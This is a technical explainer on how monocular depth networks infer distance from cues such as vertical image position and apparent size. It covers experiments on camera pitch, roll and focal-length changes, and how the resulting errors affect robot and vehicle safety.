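# Which cues learned depth and perception models rely on, and the safety consequences for robots

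## How one image can show distance, and how networks learn to read it

Monocular depth estimation uses a single camera image to estimate the distance to every visible point. The result is a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Neural networks have produced usable depth maps since about 2014, and robots, drones and driving systems now use them, largely because a camera is cheap and light. *Seeing to Drive on a Single Board* (2026), which describes a rover that drives using one camera, notes that a laser scanner (LiDAR) that sweeps a single plane misses table tops and low curbs, and that a second camera adds expense and power draw.

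An image contains no distances, so a network has to infer them from depth cues. These are image properties that indicate distance, such as how low an object sits in the picture or how large it looks. Each cue depends on some regularity in the world or in how the camera is mounted. When that regularity breaks, the network can still return a plausible but wrong depth map, and a robot that acts on it may hit something. The geometry of a simple camera shows which cues are available and what each one depends on.

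### Why one image is not enough

A pinhole camera lets light from the scene through a single point onto a flat sensor. A point X metres to the side of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels to the side of the image centre and fY/Z pixels below it. Here f is the focal length in pixels, the main one of the camera's internal parameters, or intrinsics.

Only the ratios X/Z and Y/Z reach the image, so multiplying all three distances by ten leaves it unchanged. A 15 cm model car, photographed from 2 m away by a camera 16.5 cm above a model road, can produce the same image as a 1.5 m car photographed from 20 m away by a camera 1.65 m above the road. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) notes that infinitely many three-dimensional scenes fit any one image. It cites people who lose an eye as evidence that the problem is still tractable. Their near-range depth perception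 suffers at first but often recovers as they learn to use other cues to tell which of the possible scenes is likely.

### Distance from size and distance from position

Suppose an object is H metres tall and stands Z metres away. Its top and bottom differ by H in height, so they lie fH/Z pixels apart in the image. Call that apparent size h. Rearranging gives the first formula:

**Z = fH / h**

Estimating distance from an object's height in the image requires knowing the camera's focal length and the object's true height. On a road, the true height can usually be approximated, because most objects belong to a few classes whose members are roughly the same size.

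The second formula uses the ground contact point, the place in the image where the object touches the ground. If the ground is flat and the camera sits Y metres above it, the contact point lies Y metres below the camera, and a level camera shows it fY/Z pixels below the image centre. The horizon, infinitely far away, falls on the centre itself. A small tilt of the camera shifts the horizon and the contact point by nearly the same number of pixels, so the gap between them survives. With y for the vertical image position of the contact point and yₕ for that of the horizon, both counted downwards from the centre:

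**Z = fY / (y − yₕ)**

The formula assumes flat ground and a known camera pose, meaning the camera's height, pitch (tilt up or down) and roll (tilt sideways). It doesn't depend on the object's size or kind. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact version for a camera with upward pitch θ, which in the symbols used here is Z = fY / (y cos θ − f sin θ). For small angles, this reduces to the simpler formula.

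Suppose a camera with a focal length of 721 pixels is 1.65 m above the road, and a car 1.5 m tall is 20 m away. In the image, the car is 721 × 1.5 / 20, or about 54 pixels, tall. It meets the road 721 × 1.65 / 20, or about 59 pixels, below the horizon. With the focal length known, the 20 m distance can be calculated from the first number and the car's real height, or from the second number and the camera's height.

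The two formulas are sensitive to different errors. If the vehicle is a van 1.8 m tall and the calculation assumes 1.5 m, the size formula puts it at 16.7 m, while the position formula still gives the correct 20 m. If the camera tilts down by one degree and the calculation keeps the old horizon, the scene moves up the image by about 13 pixels and the position formula puts the car at 25 m. An upward tilt of one degree gives 16.5 m. The size formula's estimate barely changes in either case. The position formula's error grows quickly with distance, because the contact point of a car at 60 m is only 20 pixels below the horizon, and the same one-degree downward tilt raises the estimate from 60 m to more than 160 m.

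Engineers knew this before deep learning. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes the road-contact method and its main sources of error: the position of the vehicle's bottom edge, the position of the horizon, and roads that are not flat. It proposes estimating the width of the vehicle ahead over many frames, since that width does not change, and then computing distance from the vehicle's apparent width. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) also warns that two degrees of pitch causes errors above 10% at typical following distances. The worked example suggests that this figure understates the error.

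### The remaining pictorial cues

Psychologists who study human vision have catalogued several more cues that a still picture can hold, and van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, draw on that work for their list:

- Occlusion: a near object hides parts of what lies behind it, which gives the order of the two but no distance.
- Texture density: gravel or grass looks finer-grained the farther away it is.
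- Linear perspective: parallel lines such as lane markings converge with distance.
- Shading: a surface is brighter where it faces the light, which reveals its shape more than its distance.
- Focus blur: objects in front of or behind the plane of focus look blurred.
- Haze: over kilometres, objects lose contrast and turn bluish.

People also use position and size to judge distance. In one experiment that van Dijk and de Croon cite, subjects wore prism glasses that shifted their view, and their distance judgements depended on how far below expected eye level an object appeared, measured as an angle. In another, the apparent size of cubes affected distance judgements even though the subjects did not know how large the cubes were.

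Van Dijk and de Croon expected only two of these cues, position and apparent size, to matter on KITTI, the driving dataset that much of the field has used for training and testing. Its images are too coarse for texture density or blur to help much, its distances are too short for haze to help much, and the other cues give little information about how far away an obstacle is.

### How networks learn depth

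The most direct training method pairs each image with measured distances and adjusts the network until its output matches them. LiDAR supplies the measurements outdoors and depth cameras supply them indoors. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), reports that LiDAR covers only about 5% of the pixels in a KITTI image and that depth cameras often fail on windows and mirrors.

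Training on stereo pairs removes the need for measured distances. Two cameras a distance B apart see a point at distance Z displaced by fB/Z pixels. KITTI's cameras are about 54 cm apart, so with the focal length above, a car at 20 m shifts by 19 pixels. During training, the network receives one image of the pair and predicts the shift of every pixel. A program uses those shifts to reconstruct the other image, and training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the real image. After training, the network predicts the shifts, and therefore the distances, from a single camera's image.

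Video works in a similar way, with a later frame in place of the second camera. A second network, trained together with the first, estimates how the camera moved between frames. Unlabelled video from one camera is not enough to determine the scale, because the frames would look the same if every distance and the camera's movement both doubled.

Since about 2020, developers have also combined datasets from very different sources. The labels often disagree in scale, so the training procedure for the MiDaS network scaled and shifted each prediction to best fit its label before measuring the error. Depth Anything used a larger pool of 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million more that other models had labelled. Researchers call the resulting networks depth foundation models, a term for large depth networks that learn from many datasets and are meant to work on images from any source.

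Many of these models estimate relative depth, which is distance up to an unknown scale and often an unknown offset. When both are unknown, if a map D is a valid answer, so is αD + β for any positive α and any β. Metric depth is distance in metres. *Seeing to Drive on a Single Board* points out that a robot's planner cannot use a relative map to determine that a chair is 1.2 m away. Metric depth is harder to estimate from an arbitrary camera, partly because using a longer lens can produce much the same picture as moving closer.

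Two metrics dominate the scoring. AbsRel is the absolute difference between estimated and true depth, divided by the true depth and averaged over all pixels. δ1 is the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. If a car is 20 m away and the network places it at 16.5 m, the estimate is off by 3.5 m, a relative error of 0.175, but still counts as correct for δ1. Both metrics average over pixels, so a wide stretch of road affects the score far more than a distant pedestrian does.

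The best models now do very well on these measures. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, their own FoundationGeo reached an AbsRel of 4.85% and a δ1 of 98.25% on KITTI. On scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, it scored 28.55% and 74.10%. Before scoring, Liu and colleagues fitted a scale and an offset to the true depth, even for metric models, so a network could get every distance wrong by the same factor without affecting its score.

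### Why training rewards any cue that works

None of these methods specifies how a network should estimate distance. Training lowers the error on the training images, and the network can come to rely on any image property that helps lower it.

Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded the KITTI dataset from one Volkswagen station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, in daylight on five days in the autumn of 2011, with every camera 1.65 m above the road (*Vision meets Robotics*). fY is therefore constant, about 1,190 with the focal length used above, and the horizon barely moves, so the pixel row almost determines distance along a flat road. A network can score well by learning which row goes with which distance, and the four networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested did rely on vertical position and ignore apparent size. Test images from the same car follow the same pattern, so a good test score cannot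 reveal that a network relies on it.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Vertical position in the image is a geometrically valid cue to distance wherever the ground is flat, but it becomes a shortcut when the relationship the network has learned holds only for one particular camera height and pitch. The errors appear under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

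Koledić and colleagues measured the effect by training a plain depth network on KITTI and running it on four other driving datasets, each with its own camera set-up. They also trained a variant that predicts, for each pixel, the image row of the ground beneath that point. The ground formula then converts that row into a distance in metres, using the actual camera's focal length, height and pitch.

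| Test dataset | δ1, plain network | δ1, conversion by the ground formula |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (training source) | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| DrivingStereo | 23.0% | 87.3% |
| Waymo | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| Argoverse | 6.0% | 64.7% |
| DDAD | 76.3% | 73.6% |

Both networks were trained on the same streets and tested on the same unfamiliar ones. The conversion recovers most of the lost performance on three of the datasets, so the plain network's collapse there must be due more to the camera than to the scenery. DDAD is the exception, perhaps because its camera's focal length and mounting produce a relation between image row and distance similar to the training camera's.

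Other training data can favour other cues. In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023) rendered 23,800 images of black cylinders on a white background, in which relative size was meant to be the only cue. The DenseDepth network ranked among the best on these images after training on indoor photographs and among the worst after training on KITTI. The study is small, and the researchers describe it as preliminary. Bare cylinders also look like neither a room nor a street, so the KITTI version may have done badly for reasons other than failing to use relative size. But both versions had the same architecture, so the training data is the most likely cause of the difference.

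### From depth map to motion

A robot needs other software to turn a depth map into movement. In the classical arrangement, a program first converts each pixel and its depth into a point in space by inverting the pinhole projection. It then enters the points in an occupancy map, a grid whose cells are marked free or blocked. A planner searches for a path through the free cells, and a controller converts the path into steering and speed. The software aligns successive maps using an estimate of the robot's position.

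Some systems skip steps between estimating depth and moving. The drone in *GPS Denied IBVS-Based Navigation and Collision Avoidance of UAV* (2025) applies a threshold to relative depth, treats anything nearer as an obstacle, and swerves left or right. The threshold does not correspond to a fixed distance in metres. In *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026), a trained policy turns depth maps from four cameras directly into velocity commands ten times a second, without building an intermediate map in which an engineer might spot a missing obstacle.

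Overestimating distance is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the estimate is too short, the robot brakes or detours unnecessarily. If it is too long, the planner treats occupied space as free. Suppose a car's camera has the uncorrected one-degree dip described earlier, and the car starts to brake when the position formula puts a stationary vehicle 20 m ahead. The true distance is then 16.5 m, and at 50 km/h the car covers the missing 3.5 m in a quarter of a second. That is a significant delay, since Stein and colleagues cite a 1992 Daimler-Benz estimate that half a second of extra warning would prevent about 60% of rear-end collisions.

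Wider safety margins help only if the size of the error is predictable, and *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) notes that the noise in estimated depth can change with viewing angle and lighting. *MonoMPC* (2025) reports that depth from foundation models was too noisy for direct collision checks in cluttered spaces. MonoMPC instead feeds the estimated depth to a second model, which learns from safe and unsafe trajectories to predict how much clearance a planned movement will leave, along with the spread of that prediction. In real-world trials, this raised success rates ninefold over NoMaD, a learned navigation policy, and sevenfold over a standard robot software stack. However, the second model learns how much depth error to allow for from its training runs, and a new camera mount could produce errors unlike any in those runs.

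## Vertical image position and the ground contact point

In an ordinary road photograph, a car's size and its vertical position in the image indicate the same distance, so a correct estimate does not show which of the two cues a network used. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore edited photographs to make the cues disagree. They examined only the resulting depth maps, not the networks' internals.

### Cars pasted into road scenes

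All four networks were trained on driving images: MonoDepth on stereo pairs, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner on video, and Semodepth on both stereo pairs and LiDAR measurements. The researchers cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted each one into another KITTI scene with free space in the same lane, which gave 1,862 pairs of object and scene. They then moved each object from its original distance to three times that distance, in steps of a tenth of the original distance. The true distance to a pasted car was unknown, so they tested whether the estimated distance grew in the right proportion. They read the estimate from a flat patch on the car's front or rear, because a network might use a car's size to infer its length but not its distance.

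Each object moved away from the camera in three versions. In the first, it shrank and rose towards the horizon, as a real receding car does. In the position-only version it rose without shrinking, and in the size-only version it shrank while its ground contact point stayed fixed. The 1.5 m tall car from the earlier example is 54 pixels tall at 20 m and meets the road 59 pixels below the horizon. At 40 m both numbers should halve, to 27 and about 30. The position-only version keeps the car 54 pixels tall but puts its contact point 30 pixels below the horizon, as a 3 m tall car would look at 40 m. The size-only version makes the car 27 pixels tall but leaves its contact point 59 pixels below the horizon, as a 75 cm tall car would look at 20 m.

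Three of the networks stayed close to the true change in distance when both cues were intact, while LKVOLearner overestimated it. All four still gave roughly the right distance when position was the only cue, though Semodepth's estimates were somewhat too near and the other three networks' were somewhat too far. When size was the only cue, no network's estimates changed with distance.

That last result is geometrically possible, since a 75 cm car at 20 m would produce the size-only picture. In TU Delft's *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, a plain-language account of the study, van Dijk says that a shrunken car low in the picture also looked to the researchers like a remote-controlled toy close by. The test does show, however, that the networks did not use the fact that cars are hardly ever 75 cm tall.

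Size had some effect, since MonoDepth's estimates varied more when the size cue was removed. But the effect does not look like the ordinary use of size to judge distance. A network that relies on size should underestimate the distance to a car that is moved up the image without shrinking, and three of the four networks overestimated it.

### Camera pitch and roll

A network could estimate the horizon's position in each image, for instance from the point where lane markings converge, or it could behave as if the camera always had the same pose as in training. The second approach would work quite well on KITTI, where the horizon barely moves.

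Van Dijk and de Croon checked this by recovering the horizon implied by MonoDepth's output. On a flat road, the displacement between two stereo images, fB/Z, equals B(y − yₕ)/Y, so it increases linearly from zero at the horizon. They fitted a line to the road portion of each output, extended it to zero, and compared the resulting horizon with the one obtained from LiDAR measurements for the same image. The slope of this comparison would be 1 if the network fully tracked the camera's pitch and 0 if it assumed a fixed pose. Across 1,892 images, MonoDepth's slope was 0.60.

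However, the correlation was only 0.50, and the true horizon in these images moves by no more than about 10 pixels either way. Noise in the LiDAR-based horizon would flatten the slope by itself. A second experiment removed both problems. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped each image at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, to imitate two to three degrees of pitch, and used the depth map of the central crop as the reference. The first version of their paper, which covers only MonoDepth, reports a slope of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.92 for this test. The under-correction is therefore real, though a little milder than 0.60 suggests, and all four networks underestimated the shift.

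The estimated distance to obstacles also changed with the crop. Cropping does not change the number of pixels between a car and the horizon, so a network that relied only on that gap would have produced the same estimate for every crop. The networks must have relied at least partly on the car's position in the frame.

Roll gave the same pattern. The researchers cut out regions tilted by up to 10 degrees and measured the angle of the road surface in the depth maps. Every network detected the tilt but underestimated it. Unlike pitch, roll lowers contact points on one side of the image and raises them on the other. Suppose two parked cars stand 20 m ahead, one 200 pixels to the left of the image centre and the other 200 pixels to the right. Two degrees of roll move their contact points by about 7 pixels in opposite directions. Without any correction for roll, the position formula puts one car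 at 18 m and the other at 23 m.

### What one degree of pitch does to a distance

The study reports the effect of pitch on obstacles as a shift in pixels. For the camera in the earlier example, one degree of pitch moves the image by about 12.6 pixels. If a network corrects 60% of that, about 5 pixels remain. When the camera dips and the scene shifts upward, this remaining error puts the contact point of a car at 20 m only 54.5 pixels below the assumed horizon, instead of 59.5.

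| Share of the shift corrected | Car at 20 m reads as | Car at 50 m reads as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | 106 m |
| 60% | 22 m | 63 m |
| 71% | 21 m | 59 m |
| All | 20 m | 50 m |

These figures illustrate the geometry and were not measured on a network. They assume that an obstacle's estimated distance lags behind the pitch by the same share as the estimated horizon does. If so, a car programmed to brake when it estimates that the vehicle ahead is 50 m away would start braking at an actual distance of 41 m, about 0.6 seconds late at 50 km/h.

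If the assumed horizon is wrong by Δ pixels, the estimate of 1/Z is wrong by Δ/(fY), the same amount for every object on the road. Many evaluations of relative depth fit a scale and an offset to the inverse depth before scoring, and the offset removes this constant error. A network could therefore get the depth wrong in every image of a flat road taken with a pitched camera without lowering its score. These evaluations are more likely to reveal errors from camera roll, because those errors vary from left to right and no single offset can remove them.

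### Transformers and depth foundation models

The 2019 study tested convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole image. Later depth networks mostly use transformers, which divide the image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the pasted-car test on one of these, DPT, with the same 1,862 pairings. DPT relied less on the contact point than MonoDepth did, and it was accurate at the longer distances when both cues were present, but changing the car's size alone still did not change its estimates.

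Mortimer and Wünsche caution that DPT's weaker reliance on the contact point could be due to either its architecture or its training data, since it differs from MonoDepth in both. DPT had trained on a large mixture of datasets before its final training on KITTI.

Nobody appears to have published the same test for current depth foundation models. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 11 recent metric depth networks in November 2026 and still cited the 2019 study as its source on which cues such networks use. The available evidence on the newer models is indirect.

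Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, froze 20 large vision models and trained small add-on networks, called probes, to read six depth cues from the models' internal activity. For vertical position, the probe had to find the horizon line in photographs tilted by up to 30 degrees. Depth Anything V2 ranked first on average across the six cues. The information is therefore probably present in its internal activity, but probing cannot show whether the model uses it to estimate depth.

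A second, behavioural result is hard to interpret. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, found that Depth Anything V2 treats a digitally enlarged photo almost as if the camera had moved closer, and they attribute this to apparent size. But enlarging a photo also stretches the distance from the horizon to each contact point by the same factor, so a network that used only vertical position could make the same mistake.

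The most direct recent evidence on camera pose is about roll. In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) rotated the test images of five datasets by random angles. Depth Anything V2's AbsRel rose from 0.096 on level images to 0.109 with rotations of up to 15 degrees and 0.127 with rotations of up to 90 degrees. For Marigold, which adapts an image-generating model to depth, it rose from 0.130 to 0.146 and 0.200 under the same rotations. These scores were computed after fitting a scale and an offset, so they measure only distortions of the scene's shape. Rotating an image also changes its effective resolution, but accuracy still declined when the researchers cropped the rotated images to rule out that effect.

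Tilting the image by up to 15 degrees raises error by about 14%, which is moderate. Cars seldom roll that far, but drones and handheld cameras routinely do. The experiment does not isolate vertical position, because tilting a picture of a room also tilts the walls and table legs, and a network that had learned to rely on upright table legs would do just as badly. It does show that camera pose still affects these models' accuracy, even after training on millions of images.

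### Objects of any kind, provided they stand on flat ground

Relying on the contact point has an advantage, since the same position formula applies to a car, a cow and a fallen mattress. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted in shapes unlike anything in the training data, MonoDepth placed them at a distance that seemed to depend on their lower edge. A network that used size alone would have had no basis for estimating that distance. However, an object may not appear in the depth map at all, as the same study's tests of texture and shadow show.

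The cue goes wrong when the lowest visible point of an object isn't on the plane of the road. If that point lies r metres above the plane, it appears f(Y − r)/Z pixels below the horizon, and the position formula returns

**Z × Y / (Y − r)**

instead of Z. The same expression covers several situations that look quite different from the driver's seat:

- Slopes. A steady hill does no harm, because the car tilts with it. A change of gradient does. If the road has risen by half a metre at a point 50 m ahead, a car standing there reads as 72 m away. If it has fallen by half a metre, the car reads as 38 m away.
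- Overhanging objects. The arm of a barrier 1 m above the road, or a load sticking out of a truck at that height, reads as 51 m away when it is 20 m away.
- Hidden contact points. If a low wall covers the bottom half metre of a car at 20 m, and the network takes the lowest visible edge for the contact point, the car reads as 29 m away.

These errors again come from the formula, and a network that also uses other cues may do better. But except for the falling road, every error in the list is an overestimate, which is more dangerous than an underestimate. As r approaches the height of the camera, the estimate goes to infinity, and above that height the formula has no valid answer. For a camera on a car roof, this limit mostly affects bridges and branches, but for a floor robot with its camera 30 cm up, it affects chair seats and table tops.

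People seem to handle part of this problem by taking the background into account. Van Dijk and de Croon cite a 1966 experiment by William Epstein in which subjects who saw objects against a background that resembled a ceiling judged those lower in the visual field to be farther away. This reverses the usual rule, but it is correct for hanging objects. None of the pose tests on depth networks checks whether the networks make the same switch.

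### Training data or architecture

The 2019 study did not establish what causes the reliance on vertical position. It suggested two possible causes, the lack of variation in the training images and a property of convolutional networks, which recognise a pattern equally well anywhere in the image but not at every size. The second would explain why the networks neglect size, but it explains the reliance on position less well, because a filter that works identically everywhere has no direct information about which row it is in. *Camera Pose Matters* (Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes, 2020) notes that convolutions can partly overcome this limitation by using artefacts at the image border.

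Transformers have a more obvious source of position information, because they attach a position code to every image patch. Vision-language models also tend to judge objects higher in the image to be farther away, and *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) traces this tendency to the position code. Reversing the vertical part of the code mainly changed the depth answers that had followed the object's height in the image. Position can therefore reach the output in both kinds of network, by different paths. This explains how the networks can rely on position, but not why they learn to.

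The evidence favours training data as the reason models rely on vertical position. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* that nearly every driving image teaches the link between height in the picture and distance, while examples that teach other cues are comparatively rare. They tried to weaken the link by training on spliced images. They replaced part of each image, in horizontal bands, with the matching part of another, and half the time swapped the upper and lower pieces. Stereo training still works on these images because the two views in a pair differ only by sideways shifts. Absolute relative error (AbsRel) on KITTI fell from 0.107 to 0.102. Three established methods of cutting or mixing images did less well in the same comparison, at 0.105 to 0.115.

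The gain is small, and Peng and colleagues did not repeat the pasted-car test on their network, so it isn't certain that the network learned to rely less on position. More varied images could have helped for other reasons.

In 2026, Tang and colleagues found that error grew with the roll angle up to about 60 degrees, then unexpectedly fell near 90. They attribute the drop to the small share of phone and camera photos that people leave sideways. If they are right, the models do better near 90 degrees because their training data happened to include images at that angle, which could not be predicted from the architecture.

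*AerialMetric* (2026) reports a similar dependence for drone images. General-purpose metric models lost accuracy sharply between 80 m and 120 m of altitude and failed badly when the camera pointed straight down or at oblique angles. One of them, MoGe-2, became accurate across all the tested angles and altitudes after further training on aerial images, with no change to its architecture. Roofs and treetops had also been new to the model, so pose accounts for only part of the improvement.

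A cleaner experiment would be to train one architecture twice on the same streets, once with a fixed camera and once with a varied one, and then run the pasted-car test on both models. For now, the data explanation is well supported for the failure to correct for camera pose. It is less well supported for the failure to use size, because DPT was trained on far more varied images and still did not respond to size alone.

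### What training on more camera poses achieves

If narrow training data is the cause, the obvious remedy is to widen it. Random cropping is the simplest way, but it shifts the image's centre while keeping the old depth values, so the picture and its depths no longer fit an ordinary camera. Zhao and colleagues instead simulated small camera rotations and recomputed both the picture and the depths for the new viewpoint. They left out changes in camera height because moving the camera would expose surfaces missing from the original photo.

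They also tried giving the network the camera's pose. For each pixel, their program calculates how far away the floor or ceiling of an empty room would be, given the camera's height, pitch and roll, and passes the resulting map to the network along with the photo. A network given only this map, without the photo, still estimated the floor's depth well. *DAPM* (2026) applies much the same idea to drones. Its network receives the distance to the ground, calculated as if the ground were flat, and its estimates may differ from that distance.

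Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on computer-generated indoor scenes from InteriorNet and real ones from ScanNet. In one experiment, they trained on images with the dataset's usual mix of camera poses and tested on images with much more evenly spread poses. In the other, they trained only on images from cameras held nearly level at about 1.5 m and tested on the usual mix. The table gives AbsRel, where lower is better.

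| Training method | Usual to even mix, InteriorNet | Usual to even mix, ScanNet | Narrow to usual mix, InteriorNet | Narrow to usual mix, ScanNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.317 |
| Random cropping | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.227 | 0.289 |
| Simulated rotations | 0.168 | 0.166 | 0.237 | 0.283 |
| Pose as input | 0.106 | 0.154 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
| Rotations and pose | 0.091 | 0.143 | 0.216 | 0.277 |
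| Unmodified, tested on its training mix | 0.154 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.177 |

Simulated rotations help everywhere, but modestly. In the narrow-training experiment they remove only about a quarter of the extra error that new poses cause, and on InteriorNet plain cropping has a slightly lower AbsRel despite its faulty geometry. Rotations of a few degrees also cannot prepare a network for a camera at a different height. *CHARM3R* (2025) shows that changing the camera height makes vehicle detectors estimate distances systematically too near or too far.

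Giving a network the camera pose as an input helps far more when the training poses vary. It has almost no effect when they are nearly constant, probably because a network cannot learn what an input means if it hardly ever changes. The pose does not need to be exact. On InteriorNet, the pose-aware network still outperformed the unmodified one when the pitch it received was wrong by nearly 5 degrees or the height by nearly 30 cm.

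Tang and colleagues tested several remedies for roll. On test images rotated by up to 90 degrees, their baseline model had an AbsRel error of 0.135. Training on randomly rotated images reduced this to 0.119 but slightly raised the error on level images, from 0.100 to 0.104. Turning each image upright before estimating its depth reduced the error on rotated images to 0.112, even though the network that estimated the angle was off by 26 degrees on average. Their full method reached 0.106 by combining both steps with six auxiliary training tasks whose answers do not depend on rotation, such as whether one object hides another. Levelling alone therefore achieved most of the improvement, and a robot with an inertial sensor can measure its tilt much more accurately than a network can estimate it from a photo.

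The narrow-training result is discouraging for driving, because a fleet that records all its data with one camera mount produces a pose input that barely varies. Simply adding that input is therefore unlikely to prepare the network for a different mount. The ground-formula conversion that Koledić and colleagues used avoids this problem because the network doesn't have to learn the effect of camera height from the training data.

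## Apparent size, focal length and errors of overall scale

Both distance formulas, Z = fH/h and Z = fY/(y − yₕ), are proportional to the focal length f, so a network that uses half the real f gets half the real distance for every object in the image. This is a scale error, which multiplies all distances in an image by the same wrong factor. The depth map still looks right because the objects keep their order and relative distances, but a robot arm reaching for a cup 60 cm away would stop 30 cm short.

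Networks either receive the camera's intrinsics as an input, estimate the focal length from the image, or predict distances in metres directly from the pixels without representing focal length. In November 2026, Noor and Arifin published a simple test of how well each approach handles a change in focal length.

### The digital-zoom test

The network estimates depth for an ordinary photo. A program then crops the photo to the middle 1/s of its width and height, enlarges it to the original size, and runs the network on the enlarged crop. The program then compares the two depth estimates at the points that appear in both pictures.

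Cropping an image and enlarging it by a factor s moves a point from fX/Z pixels beside the image centre to sfX/Z pixels. A camera in the same place with a focal length of sf would have taken the same picture, apart from fine detail that enlargement cannot restore. Nothing in the scene has moved, so a correct network should return the same distances. If it also estimates the focal length, that estimate should be multiplied by s. The test needs no measured distances, because it compares each network's estimates before and after the enlargement.

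The car from the earlier examples is 20 m away and 54 pixels tall, with a focal length of 721 pixels. A 2× zoom makes it 108 pixels tall and doubles the focal length to 1,442 pixels. The size formula then gives 1,442 × 1.5 / 108, which is still 20 m. A calculation that keeps the old focal length gives 10 m.

Two exponents summarise how a network responds:

**depth after zoom / depth before zoom = s^(−α)**

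**estimated focal length after zoom / before zoom = s^β**

A correct network has α = 0 and β = 1. With α = 1, a 2× zoom halves every predicted distance, as if the camera had moved to half the distance. Noor and Arifin fitted one pair of exponents per image, across zooms of 1.25×, 1.5×, 2× and 3×.

If a network works out distance from apparent size, the two exponents are linked. Such a network places an object of width L that spans ℓ pixels at a distance of f̂L/ℓ, where f̂ is its estimate of the focal length. The zoom multiplies ℓ by s and f̂ by s^β, so the distance changes by a factor of s^β / s, or s^(β−1). By definition it changes by s^(−α), which gives

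**α + β = 1**

A network that always assumes the same focal length has β = 0, and therefore α = 1.

### Why a zoomed photo matches a squashed scene

A zoom is hard to detect because sfX/Z equals fX/(Z/s). Multiplying the focal length by s therefore produces the same image, pixel for pixel, as keeping the original lens and moving every point to 1/s of its distance, with its height and sideways position unchanged.

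After a 2× zoom, the picture could show an ordinary car 20 m away through a longer lens, or a car 10 m away that has a normal width and height but is only 2.25 m long instead of 4.5 m. Apparent size cannot distinguish the two scenes, because widths and heights are normal in both. A network would have to recognise that the car is too short from front to back, that the corners of buildings are no longer right angles, or that the lane markings converge at the wrong rate.

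Some pictures contain no such evidence. A wall that squarely faces the camera is still a flat wall after squashing, so no network can pass the test on a picture of one unless it receives the focal length from elsewhere. Noor and Arifin acknowledge that the ambiguity between focal length and depth has long been known, but their version makes it exact enough to measure.

### Results on 800 images

The main experiment used 200 images each from KITTI, the indoor dataset NYUv2, and the indoor and outdoor halves of a laser-scanned dataset called DIODE. The last column of the table is calculated from α and shows how a 3× zoom would change an estimate of 20 m.

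| Model | Source of the focal length | α | β | 20 m becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 Small | None | 0.95 | – | 7.0 m |
| Depth Anything V2 Base | None | 0.85 | – | 7.9 m |
| ZoeDepth | None | 0.61 | – | 10.2 m |
| Depth Pro | Estimated | 0.31 | 0.65 | 14.2 m |
| MoGe-2 Small | Estimated | 0.36 | 0.56 | 13.5 m |
| UniDepthV2 Small | Estimated | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.8 m |
| Metric3D v2 Small | Input, correct | −0.07 | – | 21.6 m |
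| Metric3D v2 Small | Input, outdated | 0.93 | – | 7.2 m |

A 3× zoom reduced the distances predicted by Depth Anything V2 Small to about 0.35 of their earlier values, nearly as if the camera had moved to a third of the distance. The model's absolute relative error (AbsRel) on the same pixels rose from 0.336 to 0.652. The three models that estimate focal length did better, but at 3× their focal length estimates grew by a factor of only 1.63 to 2.05 instead of 3.

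The two rows for Metric3D v2 differ only in the focal length given to the model. The second uses the original photo's value, as happens when software crops or resizes images after calibration and nobody updates the intrinsics. That mistake alone adds 1 to α. Correct intrinsics keep the overall scale steady, but they don't guarantee an accurate depth map. Even with them, the model's AbsRel rose from 0.148 to 0.358 at 3×.

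Larger models improved only a little. The large version of Depth Anything V2 had an α of 0.73. DA3-Nested, the largest model in the study with 1.7 billion parameters, still had an α of 0.56 even though it estimates its own focal length. UniK3D was the best of the models without access to the true camera, at 0.16.

Zooming in makes predicted distances too short, while a wider lens makes them too long, which is more dangerous. When Noor and Arifin shrank whole images to half size on a plain canvas, Depth Anything V2 Small's predicted distances grew by a factor of 1.76, enough to turn 20 m into 35 m. An image with a blank border is unnatural, so the exact factor may not carry over to a real lens, but the direction of the error follows from the geometry. If a technician replaced a robot's camera with a wider one, a network that never receives the focal length would probably place obstacles too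 far away.

### Blur, lost surroundings and real lenses

A digital zoom also blurs the picture and crops out the surroundings, and either could have caused these errors. To test blur, Noor and Arifin shrank each image to half size and enlarged it again, which loses as much detail as a 2× zoom but keeps the whole view. The distances predicted by Depth Anything V2 Small changed by 1.3%, and no model's changed by more than 4.1%.

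They then compared digital with optical zoom. On 50 static scenes that another team photographed from a tripod with a 24–240 mm zoom lens, Depth Anything V2 Small had an α of 0.76 for both the real lens and the digital zoom. MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2 did worse with the real lens than with the digital zoom. Depth Pro passed, with an α of −0.08. It also passed on outdoor DIODE images (−0.01) but not on KITTI (0.35) or NYUv2 (0.46), so whether it fails depends on the type of scene.

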